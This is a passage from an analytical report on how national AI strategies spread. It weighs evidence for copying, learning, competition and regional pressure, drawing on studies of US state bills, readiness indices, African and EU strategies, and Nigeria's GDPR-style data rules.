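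The numbers in this example are invented. Country A has no strategy at the start of 2024. Its starting level is −3, its policy capacity adds 1 and the year adds 0.5, for a total of −1.5. With no exposure, its odds of publishing that year are *e*^(−1.5), or 0.22, which is an 18 percent chance. Let *r* be 1.5, and suppose that four other countries matter to A: P and Q, which have strategies, and R and S, which don't.

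| What the weights measure | Countries that count | Exposure | A's chance of publishing | Influence this might detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared border | P, Q | 1.00 | 50% | Learning from neighbours or mimicking them |
| Competing exports | R, S | 0.00 | 18% | Competition |
| Same donor | P, R | 0.50 | 32% | Templates or coercion |
| Shared language | P, R, S | 0.33 | 27% | Officials reading each other's texts |

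For the donor row, the calculation is −1.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = −0.75. The odds are then 0.47, and the chance is 0.47 / 1.47, or 32 percent.

A second country, B, has the same traits as A but the opposite position: its export rivals have all published and its neighbours have not. In 2024 A publishes and B does not. Under the border weights, A had a 50 percent chance of publishing and B an 82 percent chance of not publishing, so the probability of this outcome was 0.41. Under the export weights it was 0.18 × 0.50, or 0.09. The actual events were therefore about four and a half times as likely under the border weights. Two countries are too few to settle the question, but these ratios multiply over hundreds of country-years, and a researcher can re-estimate *r* for each set of weights and see which predicts best.

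The method deals with Galton's problem only to the extent that the traits cover the common causes. For example, half the governments without a strategy in a rich region might publish one each year, and a fifth of those in a poor region, with none of them looking at any other. After one year, the remaining rich countries have many neighbours with strategies and the remaining poor ones have few. In the second year, half of the remaining rich countries publish, against a fifth of the remaining poor ones. A researcher who leaves out wealth will find a strong effect of neighbours that doesn't exist.

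The year term has the opposite weakness. If every government took its lead equally from Canada, Britain and Singapore, exposure would be the same for all governments in any given year, and the model could not separate exposure from *c*. Copying a few world leaders, a quite plausible explanation for AI strategies, would then look like a global shock. Researchers can detect this copying only if some governments follow those leaders more closely than others and the weights reflect the difference.

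There are also rather few strategies to analyze. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten adoptions for each quantity a model estimates, so 95 strategies would allow nine or so, and separate terms for the years from 2017 to 2025 would use up eight. A simple curve for time uses fewer terms but captures sudden events poorly. Even a good adoption model would explain only why a government published when it did, not what it wrote.

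### Searching for shared wording

Text-reuse detection looks for shared wording in documents. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a report by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, applied it to 1,804 American bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and April 2025. The report examined how many resembled three "model bills", ready-made texts that outside organisations offer to legislators. One reportedly came from the software company Workday, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council.

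The researchers split each text into sentences and ignored any with fewer than ten words, because short ones match by accident. They compared the model bill's sentences with those of each real bill and scored the similarity of each pair by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 percent or more.

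The score is easier to illustrate with words than with characters. If a drafter replaces 3 words in a 20-word sentence, there are 3 deletions and 3 insertions out of 40 words across the two sentences, so the score is 85 percent. With 5 replacements it falls to 75 percent, and the sentences no longer count as a match. A copied sentence is therefore still detected if the drafter only changes "Canada" to "Fiji", but not after a moderately careful rewrite.

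No more than 25 of the 1,804 bills were highly similar to any of the three models. But one of them, the AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in Congress in September 2024, follows the Lawyers' Committee's model almost sentence by sentence, except that it leaves out the part on data security. The bill was clearly copied from the model, because the model came out nine months earlier and the committee endorsed the bill. Without this kind of evidence, a match shows that two texts are related, but not who copied whom or whether both copied a third.

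The threshold also affects which copies a method finds. Journalists had already linked six state bills to the Workday model. Pham and colleagues' method missed the one in Connecticut but found another in Oklahoma. It also cut bills of more than 5,000 words down to the passages around AI terms, keeping 23 percent of the text on average, so it could not detect any copying in the rest.

Translation would be a bigger problem for national strategies. Pham and colleagues left out Puerto Rico's bills because their tools could not handle Spanish, and about 20 of the published national strategies are not in English. A researcher could translate everything first, but two translations of the same sentence may use different words. Software that compares meaning instead of wording would catch both translated and paraphrased copies. But it would also match the strategies of two governments that had independently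 decided to set up a research centre, which is Galton's problem again. Looser matching therefore makes each match weaker evidence of copying.

Identical wording can also mislead, because many documents quote the same international definition of AI, and a stock phrase such as "centre of excellence" needn't come from any particular source. Small, useless details are better evidence of copying, such as a repeated mistake, an odd example, or a reference to an agency the country doesn't have. Historians use shared errors in much the same way to trace the ancestry of manuscripts.

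### What American state bills suggest

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper of April 2026, is the broadest search for reused text in AI policy. It analysed more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found that copying between states was rare and mostly confined to definitions, while repetition within a state was common.

*Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a 2025 dissertation by Eunji Emily Kim that seems to use the same data, describes legislators who reintroduce a bill in a later session, near-duplicates within one session that serve as a signal, and rhetoric shared by bills in different states. Reuse across both states and sessions was limited, which Kim interprets as cautious or selective diffusion. A researcher who simply counted similar pairs would have mistaken much legislative routine for influence between states.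 For the same reason, a search of national strategies would have to exclude a country's own updates.

Drafters have good reason to copy definitions. A firm that sells software in ten states would rather work under one legal definition of AI than ten, and a drafter gains nothing by inventing another. So the copying that the study did find may reflect a wish for compatible laws more than a shortage of ideas.

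Copying can matter a great deal even when it is rare. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same scope, definitions and core obligations for companies that develop the most capable models. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the laws as an apparently deliberate set, to which Illinois added independent audits. They are only three laws among hundreds of bills, but they apply to the companies that everyone else depends on.

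It is unclear whether these results should make copying between national strategies seem more or less likely. American states share a language and a legal tradition, and their bills are easy to find, so if copying is rare there, it might be even rarer between countries. But drafters have to adapt a bill to existing statutes because it must work as law, which a strategy doesn't have to do. A ministry with two people and a deadline also has more reason to borrow paragraphs than a state legislature with its own drafting office, and the study provides little evidence about such ministries.

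### What the case for copying between countries rests on

Nobody appears to have published an adoption model of national AI strategies, or a search for reused sentences in them. *The politics of AI governance*, from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, comes closest in its aims. It sets out to explain how AI policies spread and how the traits of policies and countries affect that spread, but it gives no results yet.

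Existing computer studies compare themes. The Stimson Center analysed 213 documents from 54 countries, including national plans and reports by ministries and commissions. *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (2026) combined language processing with the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness to compare 11 governments' aims with how prepared they are. These methods can group similar strategies, but the groups would be much the same whether or not the governments had copied.

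Some of the groupings are mild evidence against simple imitation. If governments mainly followed countries like their own, culturally similar countries should have similar plans. *The quest for national AI success across the globe* reports relatively few such similarities and suggests that AI may still have been too immature for them to form. Comparing the content of strategies now could therefore give a different result than it did for the first ones.

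For now, researchers have to infer copying from the order of publication, citations of other strategies, and what officials and advisers say about the drafting. Dates can rule copying out, since nobody can copy a document that doesn't exist yet. A citation shows that the drafters knew of another strategy, but they may have added it afterwards to make their own look more respectable. Officials will probably remember learning from other countries more readily than imitating them. The best evidence would be a draft that changed after its drafters read a foreign strategy. Such a draft may be easiest to find in a small state, where so few people write the strategy that a researcher can interview all of them.

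## Governments imitating and learning from each other

*Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) draws on first-hand observation of some of the drafting, whereas almost all other research on AI strategies relies on the published texts. One of the researchers took part in three national committees over six months, and the team interviewed three policy experts who had helped to write or publicise several strategies. They then analysed 22 first-wave strategies from EU members, Norway and Iceland, totalling 1,068 pages and dating from September 2017 to February 2020.

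The team used the committee work as background for interpreting the texts. They don't report which foreign strategies the drafters consulted or which paragraphs changed as a result. We therefore learn more from their study about why governments write similar strategies than about which governments they copy.

### What drafters want from a strategy

One of the advisers interviewed said that the team had "very generic goals" in mind and wanted "something like a political mandate for action". The advisers did not describe a search for the best policy. The mandate has to cover later decisions in schools, transport, justice and energy. The strategy also has to work for companies, civil society and journalists, and officials turn it into dossiers and videos. A document with so many uses will probably be general, and general documents resemble each other even if their drafters never look abroad.

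The tone often came from higher up. In one country, an adviser said, "it was the president who imposed the rhetoric". Elsewhere the motive was fear of missing the "4th industrial revolution", or a wish to become the region's innovation hub. Another adviser wanted to calm media "hysteria". The paper quotes only two of the three interviewees and doesn't name the countries, so it is hard to say how typical these accounts are.

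General wording also protects the people who write it. Bucher and colleagues discuss an argument by Ali Guenduez and Tobias Mettler that governments tell the same stories about AI to avoid blame. A government that says something unusual about a new technology gives opponents, lobbyists and consultants something to attack. If it says what other governments say and the policy fails, it is less exposed because they said the same thing. The author who sat on the committees found this plausible, though only from informal observation. This would be calculated imitation, since the drafters needn't admire the countries they resemble or believe that the policy works.

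### The language of a race

These strategies often present other countries as rivals or benchmarks. Finland's strategy compares Europe with the United States and China and finds it "very clearly lagging behind". Iceland's places the country, which has fewer than 400,000 people, level with its Nordic neighbours. The Czech strategy describes a "global race for technological dominance", and Belgium's warns that many countries are already investing while Belgium risks "falling behind".

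National AI strategies usually start from the idea that AI is advancing whatever any one government does. The drafters then point to countries that have already acted, say what latecomers will lose, such as jobs or trained specialists, describe a hopeful future, and list the people who must bring it about. Bucher and colleagues call this pairing of fear and hope an emotional battery because the contrast between the two creates urgency.

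The reference to other countries matters most for diffusion. Belgium's drafters cited others' investments as a reason to hurry, whether or not those investments had paid off. This is competition or mimicry rather than learning, and it can reinforce itself, because each new strategy gives the remaining governments another reason to feel late. Bucher and colleagues add that it makes policy look like managing something already under way, and less like an open democratic choice.

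The study checked its reading with software that scores sentences as positive, negative or neutral based on the words they contain. Most sentences were neutral or positive, with a smaller share of negative ones in most documents. The Icelandic strategy has its warnings near the start, the Belgian one repeats them throughout, and the German one becomes more emotional towards the end. The governments shared a storyline but arranged it differently. The software can misjudge tone, for example by counting a dry sentence about risk management as negative. The study also does not show how readers felt or whether the urgency led anyone to act.

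### Who reads foreign strategies

A national strategy sometimes shows which other countries' strategies its drafters had read. Ghana's strategy proposes a Responsible AI Office to carry it out. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit that summarised the strategy, found this approach similar to Egypt's and noted repeated references to Egypt. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* dates Egypt's first strategy to 2020 and Ghana's to 2023, so Ghana's drafters could have read Egypt's. The similar institution and the references together are better evidence of borrowing than either alone.

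Governments sometimes compare policies through organised projects. The *AI Playbook* (2025), from the German development agency GIZ, sets out the policies of Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda side by side, with the support of a network of African and Asian policymakers. Governments also pay outsiders to review other countries' policies. The Dutch foreign ministry did so while preparing a strategy for AI diplomacy, and the resulting review shows unusually clearly what such work can and can't find out.

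### The Dutch review of four countries

In April 2026, Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, published *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*. It looks at the United Kingdom, Denmark, France and Singapore, which they chose for strong AI policies or for leadership in a field such as AI safety. Denmark and Singapore are small states, but the Netherlands, with about 18 million people, is too big to be one.

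The study describes each country's main policies, its international work and the bodies in charge. It then scores each country on research into AI safety and auditing; on responsibility, privacy and sovereignty; on promoting investment; and on seeking international consensus. The scores are based on the case studies, other desk research, and meetings with experts and national representatives.

None of the four scales measures whether a policy worked. Heijmans and colleagues say openly that most of the policies are so new that any meaningful evaluation would be premature. The evidence of success they do offer is of several kinds:

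- France spent about 1.5 billion euros in the first phase of its strategy, from 2018 to 2022, and had 81 AI laboratories in 2021, the most in Europe.
- Singapore ranks very high for AI skills and adoption, which they credit to its training programmes.
- Denmark aims to save at least 50 million hours of public-sector work a year by 2035.

The number of laboratories shows where money went, but not what the country gained. The Danish figure is only a target. Singapore's rankings come closest to measuring a result, but they can't show that the training programmes caused it.

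Denmark was the first country to send an ambassador to Silicon Valley. It later reduced its presence there to make room for an EU operation, as Europe's dealings with the technology companies turned from trade towards regulation. This may be the most useful example for a government thinking of copying another, because enough time has passed to see what became of the idea.

The review also leaves out governments that had an AI institute and a list of priority sectors but had poor results. If all four admired governments have both, a reader can't tell whether the institute and the list helped. Replacing one of the four with a government that had both and did poorly would have made the comparison more informative.

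Still, this is much closer to learning than to mimicry. Heijmans and colleagues identify a weakness in each model: data and sovereignty risks in Britain, little for the private sector in Denmark, no central authority in France and heavy reliance on private initiative in Singapore. They look for Dutch advantages, including The Hague's international courts, which could make the country a centre for the legal governance of AI. They tell the ministry to follow its own priorities and not "simply seek to replicate existing strategies".

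They come closest to mimicry when they discuss Singapore, whose approach they call "a compelling model for similar nations", partly because Singapore, like the Netherlands, is a small country with limited resources. But Singapore has about a third of the Dutch population and is not bound by EU law, and its strategy has so far only promised to transform the sectors it targets. The recommendation seems to rest on Singapore's reputation and on how well designed the plan looks.

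One way to tell learning from imitation is to ask what would make the reviewers withdraw a recommendation. They are learning if poor results in Singapore would make them withdraw it, and imitating if they would keep recommending the plan as long as Singapore was widely admired. Because so few results are available, even careful reviewers have to rely partly on reputation.

### Do rankings reward a strategy for existing?

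Rankings of countries' readiness for AI can fill this gap only if they measure results, but some give points simply for having a policy.

The Oxford Insights *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) rated governments on ten dimensions grouped into three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. According to *Data Critique*, a UCLA project that examined the index, the dimensions within each pillar counted equally, as did the three pillars. The index scored one dimension, the government's strategic vision for AI, from two databases of AI policies, one run by the OECD and the other by the UN's disarmament research institute. These databases can show whether a government has published a strategy, but reveal little about whether it worked.

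The government pillar had four dimensions, so the most that vision could add to the total was:

100 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 8.3 points

The technology pillar had three dimensions, including human capital. To gain 8.3 points through human capital, a government would have had to raise its score on that dimension by 75 points out of 100. A ministry can write a strategy in about a year, but educating a workforce takes decades.

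A gain of 8.3 points can move a country many places in the middle of the table, where scores are close. In the 2025 edition, Iida and colleagues ranked Chile 50th with 59.3 points and Peru 60th with 56.5, a difference of less than three points.

That edition makes it harder to score well with a strategy document alone. It has 69 indicators in six pillars, and the policy capacity pillar covers funding, international cooperation and a clear national vision. Egypt received full marks on this pillar, but Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reported that it came 51st overall, with 57.5 points. If the six pillars count equally, Egypt averaged 49 on the other five.

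Jamaica rose from 122nd to 99th between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and Iida and colleagues say that its new strategy strengthened its readiness. The strategy may well have helped, but the index also changed. According to the Tashkent Times, it went from 40 indicators, three pillars and 188 countries to 69 indicators, six pillars and 195 countries, so a country could have moved quite far in the ranking without doing anything.

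Scoring strategies also makes an index's results easy to misread. The civil society project CADE reported as a main lesson of the 2025 index that countries with high scores tend to have clear national strategies. This is partly because the strategies themselves count toward the score.

Other rankings give less direct credit for publishing a strategy, or none. The *Global AI Index*, compiled by Cesareo and White for the British news company Tortoise, treats government strategy as one of seven areas and considers spending commitments as well as strategies. Fast Company Middle East reported that Saudi Arabia ranked first of 62 countries in this area but 31st overall. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation, and regulation and ethics. It has no category for having a strategy, so publishing one would help only indirectly,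 for instance if it led to better schools or laws.

In the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, Pierre Mandon used the IMF index to look for countries worth learning from. He predicted each country's score from the complexity of its trade and research, then picked out 24 countries that scored higher than predicted. Seven are small states: Albania, Costa Rica, Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Singapore. Mandon advises governments to study comparable countries rather than world leaders, and to adapt how those countries coordinate policy rather than copy particular measures. Singapore's rules, for example, depend on decades of trust between government and industry.

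This is sensible advice, but the method can't show what the 24 did right. Mandon reads the gap between the predicted and actual score as a sign of deliberate policy, but the gap also reflects everything the prediction leaves out, such as past foreign aid, widespread English or errors in the data.

Governments notice their positions in these tables, but it is unclear whether they write strategies to climb them. Explaining Saudi Arabia's high place in the 2025 readiness index to Arab News, a Saudi official cited the clear direction set by the national strategy. The index gives the strongest incentive to write a strategy to governments that don't have one, many of them poor. Half of the strategies that governments published or announced in 2023 came from low- and lower-middle-income countries, but the growing support from development agencies that Hankins and colleagues point to explains this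 at least as well.

Rankings give governments an incentive to converge, since a copied strategy scores as well as an original one, though nobody seems to have shown that a ranking caused a government to publish a strategy. A government may lose points for reasonably deciding that it needs no separate AI strategy, perhaps because its digital plan is enough. *Case studies of AI policy development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) also found the existing global assessments inadequate for African countries. Oxford Insights both ranks governments on AI and advises them, so it has some commercial interest in their wanting to do better.

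### Rwanda and Ghana

Rwanda and Ghana, neither of which is a small state, have AI policies that look much alike. Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye, a researcher at University College Dublin (UCD), mapped what each country had in place, investigated how its policy came about, and looked for shared principles and for differences in how the governments meant to apply them. He summarises the study in UCD's *AI policies in Africa* (2025).

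Both governments promise to protect privacy, reduce bias and safeguard human rights. Both present AI as a way to reach the UN's development goals, and both have set up or plan a Responsible AI Office. Their policies differ in purpose.

| | Rwanda | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | The ICT ministry, the space agency, the non-profit Future Society and GIZ | The communications ministry, start-ups, academics, telecoms companies and public bodies |
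| Main concern | National security and control of data | Foreign investment |
| Foreign partners | Those that let it follow its own policy ("defensive") | Welcome as a start for innovation ("accommodative") |
| Intended uses | Immediate problems such as rural health care and food security | Finance, transport, education and government, with the aim of becoming a regional technology hub |

Kwarkye traces Rwanda's concern with data to the genocide and the country's history of identity-based violence. That past gives the government its own reasons to care who holds records about its citizens, even if its paragraph on data protection could come from any country's strategy. Ghana's government saw AI more as a way to attract investors and, as Techpoint Africa's *Africa's AI policy* reports from the same study, to improve the country's image as a forward-looking economy. Its strategy includes the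 phrase "leadership position in Africa", according to the text in AGORA's *Ghana National AI Strategy*.

Both governments' aims follow their own histories closely, which would be odd if they had merely taken over a foreign text. This is good evidence against simple copying. A yes-or-no count of topics, like Faveri and Bhasin's, would miss most of this connection.

The contrast in who took part is less sharp than Kwarkye's summary suggests. GIZ and UN bodies also supported Ghana's consultations, according to the Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa*. That slightly strengthens his main point, because two governments with the same foreign helper still ended up with different aims. But Ghana seems to have borrowed institutions from Egypt, which shows that a government can do so while pursuing its own aims. Two countries and one researcher's interpretation aren't enough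 to establish how often this happens.

A stated aim isn't yet a policy. Mandon writes that Ghana and Rwanda have each established a Responsible AI Office, but in April 2025 Kwarkye described Ghana's as proposed, with its structure still before the legislature. Ghana may have set it up since. Until such offices have staff and make decisions, two governments with different aims may both be doing very little.

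### The case for borrowing the structure

Similar headings may do no harm if Rwanda and Ghana could pursue different goals under them. A ministry with two people working on AI can use the usual chapters, such as skills, data, research and ethics, instead of inventing its own, and spend its time deciding what matters locally. Techpoint Africa similarly argues that copying can be useful in new fields where a country has few experts.

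Ministries may not use the saved time in this way. Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues found in *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* that many African strategies and ethics frameworks were emerging without attention to whether they suited local conditions or could feasibly be carried out.

Nigeria's 2019 data protection rules were closely modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in places almost word for word, according to Techpoint Africa. They gave companies a structure where the law had been vague, and created work for data protection officers and consultants. But they did not require companies to report data breaches and had no strong penalties. The government had copied the definitions and rights more fully than the means of enforcing them. Nigeria is only a loose parallel for a small state's AI strategy, because it has over 200 million people and its rules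 are binding, but a strategy is even easier to copy without the parts that cost money.

Kristophina Shilongo, one of Plantinga's co-authors, doesn't think "copying" is quite the right word. She told Techpoint Africa that officials from foreign development agencies join the drafting and bring what their own countries have done. She is more worried that ordinary people and organisations have too little say. She said African governments may consult for a month, while the EU can take up to six. Governments could borrow longer consultations with better evidence than they have for most AI policies, because a ministry can see within months whether the extra time changed the draft.

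## Regional blueprints and pressure from larger powers

When Dutch officials study Singapore's AI strategy, Singapore has no say in what they take from it. Regional bodies and large economies can put more pressure on other governments. The African Union can publish a model strategy for its members, the European Commission can set a deadline for EU member states, and the EU, the United States and China control markets and equipment that other governments want access to.

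### How closely national strategies match regional ones

Faveri and Bhasin found three regional AI strategies, from the African Union, the EU and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They coded these for the same goals, approaches and principles as the national strategies, then checked which items each regional strategy shared with its members' national strategies.

African governments came closest to their regional text, the African Union's strategy. Only two of the goals they set are missing from it, and the approaches and principles differ little. One difference is that some governments want to attract AI specialists from abroad, which the African Union's strategy doesn't include as a principle.

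EU members mostly agree with the Commission on regulation, economic aims and skills, but they mention human rights and national security more often, and many give less weight to diversity and inclusion. The Nordic-Baltic text shares five of the 16 listed goals and ten of the 36 listed approaches with the national strategies. Faveri and Bhasin think it works more as a declaration of shared values than as a plan.

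These results depend a good deal on how many goals the regional text covers. A text that mentions 15 of the 16 goals will match almost any strategy its members write, while one that mentions five can't share more than five. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has fifteen action areas, ranging from agriculture and start-ups to media literacy and technical standards. It would have matched most national strategies quite well even if their drafters had never read it.

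### Which came first in Africa

Faveri and Bhasin call the African Union's strategy "an effective template" for its members and suggest that governments with little policy capacity relied on it heavily. But the African Union's Executive Council only adopted the strategy in July 2024, years after several members had published their own. The table sorts the countries mainly by the adoption dates that the OECD had collected by April 2026.

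| Compared with the African Union's strategy | Countries | Of these, in Faveri and Bhasin's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda, Tunisia, Ghana, Benin, Senegal, Algeria | Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda, Benin |
| Same year, order unclear | Ethiopia, Mauritania, Zambia, South Africa (a policy framework) | All four |
| Later | Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Nigeria, Zimbabwe | Kenya, Lesotho, Nigeria |

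Two of these placements are judgement calls. The OECD dates Algeria's strategy to 2024, but the African Union, which summarised it in July of that year, says Algeria adopted it in 2021. The OECD lists Zimbabwe under both 2023 and 2026, and the later date is more likely because Faveri and Bhasin still listed its strategy as in progress at the end of 2025. They also date Nigeria's strategy to 2024, a year earlier than the OECD does.

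Four of the eleven African countries in the sample could not have used the regional text for their first strategies, though Egypt could have used it for its 2025 update. The four with 2024 strategies had probably done much of their drafting before July, but they may have known roughly what the text would say, because the African Union approved an outline in November 2023 and held online consultations in April 2024. That leaves Kenya, Lesotho and Nigeria as the clearest candidates for having followed the text.

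If the African Union's text had served as a template, these three strategies should match it better than the four early ones do. Faveri and Bhasin had the data to check this but report only the result for the region as a whole. A document from 2024 can't be the main reason for a high match that includes Mauritius's 2018 strategy.

National strategies may also have influenced the regional one. An annex to the regional strategy has a paragraph each on those of Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. In 2019, African ministers asked for a working group on AI that would build on existing initiatives. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, describes the regional strategy as an attempt to harmonise when several countries already had their own strategies. None of this shows that a particular passage came from a particular country. But the African Union advises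 governments that are still drafting to use the experience of those that have finished, so it probably passed on early members' ideas as well as its own. UNESCO also helped to write the regional strategy and advises national governments, which could make the regional and national strategies similar even if neither copied the other.

A researcher could look for some of the regional text's distinctive details in later national strategies. The text mentions "cultural renaissance", Ubuntu (a philosophy that puts the community before the individual) and Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term development plan. Agenda 2063 was well known before 2024, so a reference to it is weak evidence of copying. But a 2025 national strategy that repeated the regional text's main focus areas in the same order, with the same odd phrases, would almost certainly have drawn on that text.

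Faveri and Bhasin's own example is much weaker. They write that Kenya's aim of becoming Africa's leading AI hub directly reflects the African Union's priorities. But Rwanda's earlier policy aimed to make the country "Africa's AI lab", and Ghana's promised a leading position in Africa. The African Union wants the whole continent to do well and has no reason to want Kenya ahead of Rwanda. Kenya's aim looks more like a product of competition with other African countries.

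The African Union asked its members to write strategies in line with its own during 2025 and 2026, so it is early to judge the result. It also has little power to make them comply. In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) examined 99 of its documents and statements from 2017 to 2024 and found that most were broader digital policies or communiqués without binding force. Lesotho, with just over two million people, would be a good place to look for the African Union strategy's influence. Libya and perhaps Mauritania are the other small states that could have followed it. Kenya, Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Zimbabwe are too large to count as small states.

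### The EU's mid-2019 deadline

The EU offers a better test of regional pressure because the European Commission set a target date. In December 2018, its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* encouraged every member state without a national AI strategy to develop one by mid-2019. The Commission expected the strategies to set out investment levels and implementation measures, and wanted them to cover skills, from schools and vocational training to master's degrees and doctorates.

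The annex that contains the plan itself, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), is looser. It allowed governments to add AI to another strategy instead, and left the "exact form, contents and governance" to them. The Commission asked for a document on AI by a certain date but prescribed little of its content.

The deadline fell in 2019, the peak year for new strategies in Faveri and Bhasin's sample. European governments probably account for much of that peak. Five EU members had a strategy when the Commission made its request. Bucher and colleagues collected 22 strategies from EU members, Norway and Iceland, up to February 2020. Subtracting Norway, Iceland and the first five leaves about 15 EU strategies that appeared in the 14 months after the request. The two collections don't match exactly, since Faveri and Bhasin left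 out strategies in other languages and counted updates, such as Finland's in 2019.

The timing fits the deadline, but the Commission also named 12 governments that were already drafting strategies. All members had signed a declaration on AI in April 2018, and their officials had worked on the plan with the Commission from June to November. The deadline may have sped up the drafting in these 12 countries, but it can't have started it.

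The 11 remaining members are better evidence of whether the deadline had an effect. If each strategy in Bucher and colleagues' collection came from a different country, about 20 EU members had one by February 2020. Even if the first five and the 12 that were drafting had all published, at least three or so of the other 11 must have done so too. The deadline may have prompted them, but the number is small, and those governments could also have been reacting to their neighbours. Agence Europe's *Delay in development of national strategies on artificial intelligence* (2019) reported in February that ministers unanimously supported "AI made in Europe" but that some countries, such as Ireland, seemed likely to miss the deadline.

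The Commission's request fell short of coercion because it carried no penalty and left governments free to decide what to write. Members still faced annual monitoring and the embarrassment of publishing last. The deadline therefore explains the timing of many European strategies better than their resemblance to each other or to Japan's.

The request is also a reason to doubt the EU part of Faveri and Bhasin's comparison. Their EU text appears to be the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of 2025, but most members published their strategies years earlier. In 2019 governments were working with the 2018 plan, which calls for ethics guidelines "in full respect of fundamental rights". A government that gave human rights a prominent place in its 2019 strategy may therefore have been following the Commission of the time, even though its strategy looks different from the Commission's 2025 plan.

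### How EU ideas reached the Nordic countries

*Discursive framing and organizational venues* (af Malmborg and Trondal, 2021) is the most direct study of the EU's influence on national AI policy. It covers Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden, all of them small states except Sweden, which is just above the limit. Af Malmborg and Trondal searched systematically for government documents, analysed them, and interviewed people involved in making the policies. They expected national officials to adopt ideas from the EU, and governments with more organisational capacity to adopt more of them.

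Researchers found that the main points of the European Commission's account of AI had entered public documents in the Nordic countries to different degrees. They attribute the differences to each government's capacity to work on AI. The Commission used framing, which means defining a problem and the kind of answer it needs so that national officials start from the same place. This also affected Norway and Iceland, though neither is an EU member.

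Polcumpally (2023), who summarised the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, adds that Nordic documents began referring to EU frameworks in 2018 and that many AI initiatives came from outside government. In Finland, companies largely shaped the policy. Polcumpally attributes all this to the EU AI Act, but the study, published three years before the EU adopted that law, traced the effect of the Commission's earlier documents.

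At least one Nordic AI strategy came before the Commission's. According to NordForsk's *Annex 2*, Finland published its first in October 2017, and the Commission published its first in April 2018. By the end of 2018, the Commission counted Finland and Sweden among the five member states that already had one.

The study's conclusion about capacity seems to contradict that of Faveri and Bhasin, who think African governments followed their regional text closely because they lacked capacity. In contrast, af Malmborg and Trondal expected governments with more capacity to take up more of the EU's policy. Both could be right, because a ministry needs far fewer people to borrow chapter headings than to turn them into a programme. The Nordic governments are all rich by world standards, so comparing them reveals little about what happens when capacity is scarce.

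In *There's a kind of overconfidence that AI will solve most things*, an article by University of Agder communication staff about his 2025 doctoral thesis, af Malmborg uses stronger language than in his earlier work, saying that most Nordic AI policy is copied from the EU and adapted to local conditions. Sweden, for instance, connects it with companies like Volvo and Ikea. He found almost no disagreement about AI between parties in Swedish parliamentary debates from 2016 to 2022.

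This consensus is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. In his own example, a liberal politician supports AI because it creates growth, and an environmentalist because it could free up workers' time. They could have reached the same position without the EU. His account of where the EU's ideas come from is more useful. He says the Commission built its policy on the belief that Europe lags behind the United States and China and must invest heavily to catch up. If so, competition between the largest powers influenced small Nordic states indirectly, through the Commission's description of it. Finland's 2017 strategy shows that a government could also adopt the idea of a race without the Commission's help.

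### Market pressure and partial copying

A large market's rules can influence governments that have no seat in the institutions that make those rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU and limits transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection. Governments elsewhere therefore have a commercial reason to adopt similar rules, even if the EU never asks them to. By December 2018 the European Commission was calling the GDPR "a new global standard".

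Nigeria's 2019 data protection regulation, for example, closely follows the GDPR. Kenya, Ghana and South Africa also adopted laws in the same style, according to Techpoint Africa. Their governments wanted to meet international standards, make it easier for companies to comply across borders, and show that they took rights seriously. The case mixes competition with mimicry because these governments wanted both market access and respectability.

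Nigeria's choice of what to copy from the GDPR fits the commercial motive. It adopted terms such as "data subject" and "data controller", along with the rules on consent, erasure and transfers abroad, which a foreign company's lawyers would look for. According to Techpoint Africa, it omitted children's data rights and safeguards for automated decisions. Those would have cost local companies money or needed a regulator with expert staff. The gaps could also be the result of haste. The missing safeguards for automated decisions matter most for AI, since they cover decisions that computers make about people.

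Market pressure probably has less effect on AI strategies than on laws. A European company that wants to send customer records to Lagos needs to know which Nigerian laws apply to them, but has little reason to care whether Nigeria's AI strategy has a chapter on ethics. Investors and rival governments may read a strategy for signs of subsidies or tax breaks. Nigeria is a large market, and a small state with fewer customers to offer has less room to leave out provisions it dislikes.

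### Rules from Europe, technology from the United States and China

The EU, the United States and China now seem to be making the wording of countries' AI policies more similar in some respects, while pushing countries toward different rules and suppliers. The EU AI Act most directly affects EU members such as Malta, but Faveri and Bhasin (2026) expect it to influence partners well beyond the EU.

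The African Union recommends risk-based rules and names the EU AI Act, along with Canadian and British proposals, among the emerging best practices to consider. But Turobov found that the Union consistently rejects imported ethics and regulatory "mimicry" in its documents, and hardly mentions China, the United States or the EU. A body can consult the EU's law and still write its own, so the two positions aren't necessarily hypocritical, but they show that official statements are a poor guide to what drafters read.

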